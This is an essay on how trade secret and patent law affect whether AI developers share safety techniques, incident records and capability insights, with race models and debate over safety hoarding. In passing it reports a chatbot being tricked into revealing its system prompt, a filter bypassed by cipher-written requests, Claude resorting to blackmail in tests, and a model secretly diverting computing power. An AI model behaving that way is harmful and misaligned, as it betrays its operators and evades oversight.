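# Trade secrets, patents and the spread of AI safety knowledge

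## How trade secrets and patents work, and what safety knowledge they cover

Trade secret law and patent law are the two main legal ways for a company to control technical knowledge it has paid to produce. Under trade secret law, the company keeps the knowledge to itself, and courts act against people who steal it or betray a confidence. A patent gives the company the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for describing it publicly. Both bodies of law are much older than artificial intelligence (AI) and developed around factories, machines and chemicals.

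Trade secrets and patents matter to AI safety because of how most companies now sell AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly offer hosted models, which run on the developer's servers so that customers see only the answers. The weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, stay on those servers. Most of what the developer knows about the model also stays within the company, including how it keeps the model from helping with crimes and how often those precautions have failed. When one developer finds a better precaution, its competitors may learn of it within weeks or never, and the law has some influence on which happens.

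### What counts as a trade secret

Two statutes govern trade secrets in the United States. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model law last amended in 1985. Every state except New York has enacted it in some form (Fromer, 2019, *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*). The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal right to sue and adopted most of the model law's substance. Under both, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The federal definition covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including methods, programs and code (U.S. Code, *Definitions*, 2021). The European Union (2016) set nearly the same conditions in its trade secrets directive and remarked that businesses value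 trade secrets as much as patents.

The threshold is low. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* cites a standard legal summary that requires only that the information give its owner a more than trivial advantage. No office registers or examines trade secrets, so an owner often learns whether it has one only by going to court.

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces the Uniform Act with its drafters' comments, several of which matter for AI. Information is not secret if the people who could profit from it already know it, so a way of casting metal that every foundry knows is not a trade secret, even if the general public has never heard of it. Reasonable measures to protect a secret can be as ordinary as telling employees that it is secret and limiting access to those who need it. An owner may share the secret in confidence with employees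 and licensees without losing protection. The definition also covers knowledge of what fails. The drafters' example is long and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work, which could be very valuable to a competitor about to try it.

An owner can sue only for misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty to keep it. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, and occasionally conduct that breaks no other law. In 1970, for example, a federal appeals court ruled against photographers who had flown over a half-built DuPont chemical plant and taken pictures of its layout. A company is also liable if it uses information that it knew, or had reason to know, someone else had obtained improperly.

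Competitors still have lawful ways to learn a secret. Two of these are reverse engineering and independent derivation, which the federal statute excludes from its definition of "improper means". Reverse engineering is working out how a product functions by studying it, and the person doing it must have obtained the product honestly, for instance by buying it. Independent derivation is coming up with the same idea on one's own. Someone who succeeds either way may use the result and may even keep it as their own trade secret, so several companies can hold the same secret at once.

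Knowledge also leaves with employees. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction used in the western states, excludes the personal skills and talents that people develop at work, although facts they have memorised may still be secrets. One court, which Fromer quotes, said that any other rule would require departing employees to erase these skills from their minds.

Trade secret law leaves lawful ways to learn a secret mainly because a trade secret has no expiry date. Without them, Fromer argues, the owner could charge what it liked forever, and might never notice valuable uses that outsiders would have spotted. Reverse engineering takes time and money, so the first inventor still gets a head start. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe the underlying expectation that a competitor's time to catch up should be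 roughly in proportion to what the invention cost. Similarly, under the Uniform Act, an injunction against someone who stole a secret normally lasts only as long as honest discovery would have taken.

The Supreme Court relied on these weaknesses in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), when it allowed states to protect secrets that their owners could have patented. It compared trade secret law to a sieve and patent law to a barrier, and saw little danger that inventors would choose trade secret protection over a patent.

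### How hosting changes the balance

Hosting a model makes its secrets much harder to discover, and Fromer's article gives the fullest account of why. For decades, software companies sold their programs as object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer executes. Object code is hard to read, but skilled programmers could use it to recover an approximation of the original source code, and vendors who objected had to rely on licence terms forbidding the attempt. When vendors moved programs to their own servers, customers no longer had the object code and could observe only the screen, what they typed and what came back.

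Machine learning increased the secrecy further, because the most valuable parts of a learned system are its training data and the resulting model, and both can stay inside the company. Few competitors can afford to collect comparable data independently. Fromer considered it essentially impossible to recover the data from the finished product, but that was a little too strong, since large language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. Fromer also cites automation as a cause, because replacing engineers with machines removes the chance that they may resign and take their general skills to a competitor.

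Fromer concluded that the law now over-protects this kind of software, but also saw that removing legal protection would not by itself reveal anything. A hosted system stays secret mainly because of where it runs. If courts stopped punishing theft of such secrets, companies might just spend more on security. Arguments about trade secret law can miss this because they tend to treat the law as what keeps the knowledge from spreading. For hosted models, the law mostly deals with leaks, departing staff and customers who go to unusual lengths to uncover the secrets.

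In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Rutgers law professor Camilla Hrdy (2025) recalls asking a panel at a 2023 trade secrets conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT. Several panellists laughed. By early 2025, OpenAI was alleging that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's outputs to develop a competing model, a practice known as distillation. Partial reverse engineering is therefore possible, but it reveals a model's behaviour much more readily than the methods behind it. A competitor who sends thousands of dangerous requests to a hosted model will find out which ones it refuses. The competitor can't tell from the refusals alone whether they come from the model's training, hidden instructions or a separate filter, let alone how the developer built that filter.

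Developers add contracts to this technical barrier. Cofone and Strandburg cite Hrdy's finding that everyone who uses ChatGPT is subject to a clause prohibiting many methods of reverse engineering. If a competitor breaks such a clause, the developer can close the account and sue for breach of contract to recover its losses. If the breach also counted as trade secret misappropriation, the competitor would face harsher remedies, and third parties who never agreed to the terms could also be liable.

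According to Rutgers Law's summary of Hrdy's *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too*, some precedents from older software suggest that breaking the terms could count as misappropriation. Hrdy argues, however, that a boilerplate clause cannot turn the reverse engineering of a publicly available model into misappropriation, because Congress made reverse engineering lawful under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and federal law overrides conflicting state law. The argument is attractive, but a court could reject it. The same Act leaves state remedies for misappropriation in place, which makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to displace them.

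Courts disagree on whether breaking terms of service counts as improper means. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) cites a 2012 ruling by a federal court in California that breaking them does not make reverse engineering improper. Hrdy notes that other courts have held that knowingly violating terms of use is improper by definition, and a federal appeals court has suggested that using a bot to collect insurance quotes from a website may be improper too.

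In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in the case that prompted Hrdy's commentary. It alleged that Pathway had used another person's medical identification number to gain full access, and had then tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. Hrdy doubts that mass-market terms of use place the public under a duty of confidentiality, and expects such cases to depend on whether the method of access was improper. Impersonating a doctor seems much more clearly improper than asking clever questions. It can also be unclear what counts as a trade secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, finds that weights and training methods easily meet the definition, while the status of a model's outputs remains open.

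Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a competitor can run the model, alter it and examine its internals, much as it could take apart a machine it had bought. But the download does not include the training data, the developer's internal test results or any filters the developer runs around its own hosted version.

### What a patent gives and what it requires

A patent's specification describes the invention, and its claims, listed at the end, define what others may not do without permission. Under a rule called enablement, the specification must contain enough information for a person skilled in the field to make and use everything the claims cover, so an inventor cannot lawfully claim a method and hold back the step that makes it work.

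An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compares the claims with the prior art (earlier public knowledge) and should reject any that cover something already known or obvious in light of it. The claims must also cover a kind of subject matter that can be patented, and it is still unclear how this rule applies to AI methods. The office normally publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, even if it hasn't yet decided whether to grant the patent. A granted patent expires 20 years after filing.

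While it lasts, a patent is a much stronger right than a trade secret. Patent infringement is a matter of strict liability, as Sprankling puts it, so the infringer's state of mind is irrelevant. A competitor who independently had the same idea generally still needs permission to use it. Trade secret law requires no permission in that case, which is the largest difference between the two regimes for a developer trying to make its own model safer.

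If a court later strikes down a patent, the company will have revealed its invention to competitors and received nothing for it. The drafters of the Uniform Act gave this risk as a reason why many businesses preferred secrecy. Fromer notes that a business can also combine the two regimes by patenting an invention and keeping secret whatever the patent rules do not force it to disclose. An AI developer, for example, might patent the design of a filter but keep secret the weights and data of the version it runs.

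A company that wants neither secrecy nor exclusivity can publish the method. Publication creates prior art, so nobody who files later can validly patent the same thing. Lawyers call this defensive publication when the purpose is to block patents, but an ordinary research paper has the same effect. Publishing does not guarantee freedom to use the method, since somebody may have filed first and their application may still be in the 18 months before it becomes public. Somebody else may also patent an improvement.

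### Three kinds of knowledge

The kind of knowledge a developer holds makes a large difference. A safety technique is a method for making a model less likely to cause harm, or for detecting that it may, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent. Incident knowledge is knowledge of how AI systems have failed or been misused, including near misses. An example is a record that for three weeks the classifier let through any request written in a simple cipher. A capability insight is knowledge that helps a developer build a more capable or cheaper model, such as the discovery that a certain mixture of training data gives the same performance for half the computing cost.

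Trade secret law can easily cover the classifier and the training mixture. Both are methods that are useful to competitors, and a developer with ordinary security will have taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Patent law can in principle also cover both, if the developer can frame the discovery as a new and non-obvious process and satisfy the rules on eligible subject matter.

No patent office would publish the incident record as an invention, however. US patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and an account of something going wrong is none of these. The developer might patent the repair, and the patent's specification might mention that earlier filters miss requests in cipher. But patent law would not require the developer to disclose that its own filter had missed such requests, on what dates, or what users obtained before the repair.

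It is less clear whether trade secret law covers the record. The drafters' comment about research into processes that do not work supports the developer's claim, because knowing which attack succeeded and which repairs failed would save a competitor real effort. The bare fact that an incident occurred is less likely to qualify, because the statutes protect information that others could profit from, and keeping this fact secret is valuable mainly because disclosure would embarrass the company. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue that some modern claims of trade secrecy involve information that is not a trade secret. In a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote, they add that companies have learned to stall calls for disclosure by applying the label to whatever is sensitive or embarrassing. Much of the information in many incident reports is probably of this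 kind.

Winning that argument would not get the report published, because a developer can keep a record private whether or not it is a valid trade secret. Trade secret status matters when someone leaks the record or an authority demands it. The patent system offers developers some reward for publishing a safety technique but none for publishing a failure.

### One classifier on three routes

Suppose Developer A invents a better version of the classifier, one that lets far fewer dangerous requests through without blocking more innocent ones. A starts using it in its hosted model in January 2027. On the same day, A either does nothing further, files a US patent application, or posts a paper describing the method. Developer B is a competitor with its own hosted model.

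How soon a patent is granted depends on the queue of applications. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report from Congress's auditor, puts the backlog at 838,000 applications in January 2025. In late 2025, an application took 26.3 months on average from filing to final decision, according to JD Supra's *USPTO’s Streamlined Claim Set Pilot Program Attempts to Address Long Pendency*. That average includes abandoned applications as well as granted ones, but excludes those in which the applicant asked for another round of examination, according to USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*. A contested application can therefore take considerably longer. In June 2026, applicants were waiting about 22 months for the first substantive reply, according to Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026).

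| Time since January 2027 | A keeps the method secret | A applies for a patent | A publishes a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | B can see that A's model refuses certain requests, and little else. B may build its own classifier by any honest means. | B is in the same position, because the application is still confidential. | B can read the method and use it, unless somebody filed for a patent on it earlier. |
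| 18 months | B knows only what it has worked out for itself or learned from the general skill of people it hired. | The patent office publishes the application. B can study the method. Using it is not yet infringement, but A may later be able to claim a royalty for that use. | B has had well over a year to use the method and improve on it. |
| About 26 months (average wait for a decision) | B may still use whatever it has found independently. | If the office grants the patent, B needs A's permission to do what the claims cover, even if B had the idea independently. | B may continue as before. |
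| 20 years | The method may still be secret. | The patent expires, apart from any extension, and anyone may use the method. | Anyone may use the method, as they could from the start. |

For the first 18 months, then, the patent spreads no more knowledge than the secret does, unless A chooses to disclose its work earlier. A can post the paper the day after it files the application and keep its patent rights. If A is applying in the US and does not intend to file abroad, it can instead ask the patent office not to publish the application before grant, in which case B would wait about 26 months to read anything.

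The paper is the quickest route, but it has no enablement rule, so A decides how much to include. A can leave out how the training examples were made or the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. The patent specification may be published later but may have to contain more, at least in principle.

The legal positions of the two developers change most when the patent is granted. B might develop the same classifier independently in month 12. B could use it indefinitely if A had relied on secrecy, but if A obtains the patent, B must take a licence, design around the claims or stop. US law has a defence for earlier commercial users, but B would have had to start at least a year before A filed. A's patent may still be hard to enforce, because B's classifier runs on B's servers and A may have as much trouble detecting infringement as B had in discovering the method.

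A cannot keep all these options open for long. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), a federal appeals court confirmed that a company that sells products made by a secret process for more than a year can no longer patent that process. Selling access to a model that contains a secret classifier would very likely have the same effect, so by January 2028 A will probably be unable to get a US patent. If A publishes the paper before applying for a patent, it has a year to apply in the United States but generally no grace period in Europe. If A keeps the classifier secret, it can still publish the paper at any time.

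The 20-year limit matters little in this field because A's method is unlikely to be worth copying by the time B is free to copy it. Twenty years before A's invention, the nearest thing to a harmful-request classifier was an email spam filter. The term would also be slightly longer than 20 years. US law extends a patent by a day for each day beyond 14 months that the patent office takes to send its first reply. At the mid-2026 average, this would add around eight months, so A's exclusive period would end in the second half of 2047.

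Now suppose that A discovers the cipher problem in month four. If A chose the paper, it is already out, and A can decide whether to correct it. If A applied for a patent, it cannot add the discovery to the pending application, because US law forbids adding new matter after filing. A could file a second application for the repair, and B would read about it 18 months later. B's classifier may have the same problem throughout, and neither trade secret nor patent law obliges A to mention it.

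## Three views on how safety knowledge should spread

Developer A can largely choose how much Developer B learns about its classifier, and governments can make some of A's choices more attractive. Writers disagree about which choice to encourage. Some favour patents, because a company that can stop others from using a method has less to lose by describing it publicly. Others favour secrecy, because knowledge that helps competitors build safer models may also help them build more powerful ones. A third group wants the law to require developers to publish their safety work.

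Hardly anyone seems to have argued for patents with AI safety in mind, so the case for them relies on general research about innovation. Supporters of secrecy and of publication have mostly written about AI directly, but they tend to discuss "openness" in general and say little about the legal rules behind it.

### The case for patents

A good safety technique may cost a lot to develop and very little to copy. If a company had no right to stop competitors from copying its technique, publishing it would let them use the company's work for free, so the company would probably keep it secret. A patent lets the company publish the method and still decide who uses it. In Big Innovation Centre's *When AI Innovation Moves Beyond Intellectual Property*, the economist Birgitte Andersen calls this exchange of protection for disclosure a "foundational bargain". Andersen argues that leading AI developers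 are abandoning it in favour of secrecy, which concentrates knowledge in a few companies and makes it harder for outsiders to check their systems.

Patents also make knowledge easier to sell. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling ideas, now called Arrow's information paradox. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, illustrates it with someone who offers to share a great idea for $1 million. The buyer can't tell whether the idea is worth the money without hearing it, but after hearing it has no need to pay. A and B would have the same problem if A offered to sell its secret classifier. If A had a patent, B could read the specification and decide what the method is worth, but would still need A's permission to use it.

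Licensing would also give A a reason to want B's model to be safer. While the classifier is secret, A gains whenever customers notice that B's model is less reliable. Once B pays a royalty, A earns more if B uses the classifier widely, and A may send engineers to help install it. Because one careless developer can endanger everybody, this is probably the best reason to want patents on safety techniques.

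However, Arrow's paradox is less of an obstacle for hosted systems than for ideas in general. A could let B send test requests to the classifier and count how many dangerous ones it catches, without explaining how it works. B could then pay to run its users' requests through A's classifier. This would make B's model safer but teach B very little, and B may not want a competitor to see what its customers are asking.

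Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, make the less familiar argument that patents help competitors cooperate. They model two firms with overlapping businesses that meet repeatedly in the market. In each period, a firm can improve its existing technology either cooperatively, by moving its product away from its rival's or developing something that complements it, or by competing directly, for instance by improving the same feature of a smartphone. The firms make no agreement, and cooperation mostly consists of avoiding direct competition.

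The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for example, that each firm earns 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both compete, while a firm that competes against a cooperating rival earns 5 and leaves the rival with 1. In a single period, each firm earns more by competing, whatever the other does. Over many periods, they might sustain cooperation if each threatened to compete forever once the other competes. But neither firm can see the other's choice, only a noisy signal of whether its own technology has become sufficiently different from its rival's.

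Boot and Vladimirov assume that a firm reveals its signal, good or bad, when it files a patent application and keeps it private when it chooses secrecy. The assumption is roughly realistic, because about half of US applications fail and most become public anyway.

If both firms file patents, they can base their behaviour on a shared record. They cooperate as long as the signals are good and compete forever after a bad one, even if it was bad luck. This threat doesn't work if the signals are private. A firm that gets a bad signal believes its rival has been cooperating, so it attributes the signal to chance. Competing to punish the rival would also reduce its own profits, so the firm keeps cooperating. The rival can predict this and has no reason to cooperate. Boot and Vladimirov conclude that the firms can sustain cooperation if both patent their improvements, but not if either relies on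 secrecy.

They also find some evidence for this in the American Inventors Protection Act, which introduced the 18-month rule for publishing US applications. Previously, the patent office published only the applications it granted. After the change, the firms it affected most wrote more about cooperation, relative to competition, in their annual reports, and their markups and operating margins rose.

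This kind of cooperation makes existing products more profitable, which gives firms less reason to replace them. They therefore invest less in disruptive technologies and abandon more of the ones they start. Employees who expect their project to be abandoned are also harder to motivate, so some firms choose secrecy to commit themselves to a disruptive project.

It is unclear whether any of this would make AI safer. Gentler competition might give developers more time for testing, and people who fear a race to build powerful AI might welcome fewer disruptive projects. But customers would pay higher prices, and one way for firms to cooperate is to avoid whatever a rival has patented. If B avoided that type of classifier because of A's patent, the patent would have stopped a safety technique from spreading. The model is more encouraging if firms instead cooperate by sharing knowledge and developing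 common standards, which Boot and Vladimirov also discuss. However, AI has several secretive firms, and one is enough to prevent this kind of cooperation.

### The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy worry mainly about the spread of capability insights. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argues that if developers released their source code and promptly published their algorithms and scientific ideas, they would all have the same algorithms and differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would then be close to the leader, and the leader would find it hard to slow down.

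Bostrom imagines that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a team that skips it. A precaution that makes the system a hundred times slower would cause the same problem. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

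Bostrom doesn't conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, and outside researchers may be less inclined than a developer's own staff to fool themselves about safety. If dangerous systems are still far off, anything developers publish now would probably have spread before those systems arrive anyway.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

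A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The answer depends on what the teams know:

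- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*.

In each case, a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The formula for full information is the easiest to understand. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2. The runner-up would then have nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore reduces its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

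The formulas give these overall probabilities of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, with half the spread in capability (*μ* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five bitter rivals (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two milder rivals (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
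| Two milder rivals, with little spread in capability (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Full information, which lets teams find out about one another, is usually more dangerous than private information, because two teams that discover they are close in capability will both cut corners. But in the last row, where enmity is low and capabilities differ little, full information is safer than private information.

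This finding is weaker support for trade secrets than it may seem. The information in the model is about who is ahead, and a secret training method doesn't hide that, because anyone can test a hosted AI model and compare it with others. The second row of the table is more relevant. Sharing capability insights would narrow the gap between developers, which has the same effect in the model as reducing *μ* and so increases the danger whatever the teams know. However, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries may reduce enmity, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

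The finding about information also depends on the more capable team always winning. In their paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead let luck affect the outcome to varying degrees. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a team so little that nobody does it. When luck matters somewhat less, the danger is greatest if each team knows only its own capability, because teams may race against rivals who are far behind. Full information is the most dangerous only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour making capabilities public at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, although they warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

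Other models support the broader concern about competition. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. Shared methods would tend to make those technologies more alike. But the paper also finds that firms may wait too long, hoping to learn from a competitor's experience.

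A separate argument for secrecy is that some people would misuse the knowledge. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors. They doubt that better defences would be enough, since some weapons, such as biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, add that even if nine developers in ten are cautious, the incautious one may be the most likely to deploy a powerful model, so publishing to everyone helps that developer most. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds a finding can still release it later. Wasil and colleagues accept that their case for restricting information depends on the leading developers being fairly responsible.

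None of this explains how safety techniques would reach B. Lemley's article suggests an answer, although it is about trade secrets in general and not AI. Lemley argues that trade secret law encourages companies to share, because without it they would spend more on physical secrecy and trust fewer people. When the court ruled against the photographers who had flown over DuPont's plant, it noted that DuPont could have hidden the site only by building a temporary roof at enormous expense, which the law made unnecessary.

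Lemley also cites Robert Sherwood's study of companies in Mexico and Brazil, where legal protection for secrets was weak. These companies built walls, hired guards and gave jobs to relatives instead of better-qualified strangers. They were reluctant to let outside manufacturers use a secret process, even those that could have used it more efficiently.

Trade secret law also helps with Arrow's paradox. A can explain the classifier to B in confidence, and sue if B uses it without paying or passes it on. Courts can sometimes infer a duty of confidence even if they never signed a contract. A could therefore share a safety technique with four other frontier developers and nobody else. Unlike a patent, the arrangement could also cover A's records of what had gone wrong.

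Lemley's argument is probably weaker for hosted models than for chemical plants, because A's servers already hide its secrets at little extra cost, as a roof would have hidden DuPont's. Even if the law lets A share safely, A may prefer to be the only developer with a good classifier.

### The case for publication

Supporters of publication think this preference is the main problem. A can still use its method after B adopts it, so once the method exists, sharing it takes little more than writing it up. If B's model then helps somebody make a nerve agent, the victims will include people who are not B's customers. A has a commercial reason to consider the sales it might lose by publishing, but little commercial reason to consider the harm B's model might do to the public, so it will tend to publish less than would be best for everyone.

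*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to frontier developers. After collecting public statements and talking to current and former employees, its author is confident that these companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. The post uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial reasons, and it suggests seven possible motives. They differ in how far a patent would help:

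| Possible motive for withholding | What a patent would change |
|---|---|
| Having a reputation as the only safe developer | A could publish the method and refuse to license it. B would know about it but could not use it. |
| Keeping a safety method that also makes the model more useful | A could publish the method and charge B for using it. |
| Being the first to comply if regulation tightens | A could publish the method and still keep its lead, by refusing licences when B needed them most. |
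| Waiting until the public cares more about safety | A would lose control of the timing once the office published the application. |
| Denying competitors a boost in capability | A could forbid B to use the method, but B could study it and look for a way around the claims. |
| Hiding a method that A finds too expensive to use | Nothing. The application would show critics what A had decided not to do. |
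| Avoiding attention to an unsolved problem | Nothing. A has no invention to patent. |

Patents are most useful to developers that want to profit from a method and least useful to those that want to avoid embarrassment. A legal duty to publish could in principle make both kinds of developer publish.

The post also gives more innocent explanations, and its author thinks these probably account for most unpublished safety research. Writing a good paper takes time, developers want to use new research in their own products first, and researchers may feel that small engineering improvements don't deserve a paper. For these cases, an accepted way to publish short, rough notes might do more good than a law.

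Unpublished research has similar effects whatever the reason for not publishing it. Other developers release models that would have been safer with the missing technique. Several companies pay separate teams to solve the same problem, and outside researchers have to guess what the companies have already done. The post says not publishing may also have a benefit, because a developer that can't copy safety research must build its own safety team, which may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully.

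To get more research published, the author suggests tax breaks, outside audits under confidentiality agreements, and a legal duty to publish safety research under certain conditions. Independent third parties might decide what the duty covers. Others have proposed limits on what developers may redact from the safety documents they already release. The author concedes that a duty might be too hard to enforce and could backfire, since a developer could relabel its safety research as capability research or do less of it.

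One commenter on the post, writing from a customer's point of view, doubted that safety against catastrophes helps to sell a model. A customer cares whether a model will damage its business, but bears only a tiny share of any risk to humanity as a whole. Even a perfectly altruistic customer would have no reason to reward a developer for doing safety research but not for publishing it. The author replied that safety against catastrophes overlaps with safety for the customer's business. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks creates an immediate expense and is also a warning sign of something worse. The commenter accepted this example, but the objection still narrows the argument. Commercial hoarding seems most likely for techniques that prevent everyday failures as well as catastrophes, and less likely for research that is only about catastrophes.

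Another commenter thought that developers suffer for being open. When Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles criticised Claude, although other companies may not have published comparable results. A second commenter replied that Anthropic had seemed to present some of this behaviour as desirable, and a third noted that Anthropic's report had described the more drastic actions as "concerning extremes". The exchange suggests that a developer canPublish a failure, explain it reasonably and still be unable to control how people interpret it. Requiring every developer to publish such results would at least prevent the most open one from seeming more dangerous than the rest because of its openness.

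The commenter also objected that much safety research improves capability as well, and gave the example of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily check themselves. The author had no good solution but suggested that a trusted intermediary might decide which details were safe to share. The post had recommended the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for a similar role. When a commenter asked about the Forum's staff, budget and achievements, the author admitted relying mostly on its own account of itself.

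Supporters of publishing knowledge of failures can point to computer security. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe how experts in that field gradually stopped relying on secrecy about how their systems worked. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained a full description of it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder. But an attacker may still find a hidden flaw. Publishing the flaw puts pressure on the owner to repair it and lets other designers avoid the same mistake.

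Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish after a delay, so that the developer has time to fix it. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and AI developers could handle many failures the same way. But this approach depends on the developer being able to fix the flaw, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

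Publishing safety research also doesn't make developers use it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that published safety research may even do harm. It argues that without regulation, cautious developers adopt the research and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and move ahead. This seems too pessimistic about techniques that make a model more useful, since reckless developers would want those too. For techniques that make a model slower or more expensive, it is a good argument for requiring developers to use safeguards as well as publish them.

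### Where the views agree

There is less disagreement about sharing safety techniques than about sharing capability insights. Despite the concerns about racing, Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues for publication but accepts that developers should withhold details of successful attacks on models already in use and research that would boost capability. Supporters of patents also want other developers to learn about safety techniques, but would let the inventor charge for their use.

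All three groups, then, want other developers to learn the method behind a filter that does nothing except block dangerous requests. They disagree more about methods that improve both safety and capability. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers intended it to make models safer, and it also helped make chatbots a commercial success.

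Nobody in this debate defends hiding a failure in order to protect a company's reputation. Supporters of secrecy have good reasons to keep attack details from the public, but those reasons don't apply to confidentially warning other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

### The questions of fact that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how companies, engineers and courts behave, which makes it possible to test.

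The case for patents depends on whether developers would apply for them. A developer that can easily hide a technique on its own servers may see little benefit in describing it to competitors, especially if it would struggle to detect copying on their servers. The techniques developers have patented, published and kept secret so far should show how attractive they find patents.

If developers do file patents, it matters whether engineers can learn anything from them. Lemley thinks patents teach very little, partly because many companies discourage their engineers from reading them. If that is true of AI, patents would spread less knowledge about safety techniques than their supporters hope, and disclosing capability insights in them would be less dangerous than supporters of secrecy fear.

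A patent that explains a technique clearly could still keep it out of use. A could refuse to license the classifier, or charge so much that B settled for a worse method, though optimists expect that A would license it to anyone who paid a reasonable fee. Because AI patents are recent, the best evidence on this may come from other industries where a company has owned the rights to something that protects people.

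Patents do almost nothing to spread knowledge of failures. Supporters of secrecy would have to show that developers warn one another in confidence, and supporters of publication would have to show that public reports are detailed enough to help a competitor. If neither happens, several developers could suffer the same failure one after another.

Supporters of publication also need the law to be able to compel disclosure. A developer may respond to a legal duty to disclose by claiming the information is a trade secret, and the duty will achieve little if courts and regulators usually accept that claim. The duty would also have to be clear enough that developers couldn't avoid it by calling their safety research something else.

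The case for secrecy depends on how long secrets last. Employees change jobs, competitors come up with the same ideas, and distillation reveals some of what a model can do. In Bostrom's example, the leader must be able to spend six months on safety without losing its place. If competitors usually catch up sooner, keeping capability insights secret would not give the leader enough time to finish that work.

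## What AI developers patent, publish and keep secret

The best-known AI developers apply for few patents, and few of those cover safety techniques. They publish more about safety than about how they build their models, but rarely enough for a competitor to copy their precautions. The evidence is better on patents than on publication, because patent offices eventually publish most of the applications they receive, while nobody outside a company can count the papers it withheld.

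### How many patents developers apply for

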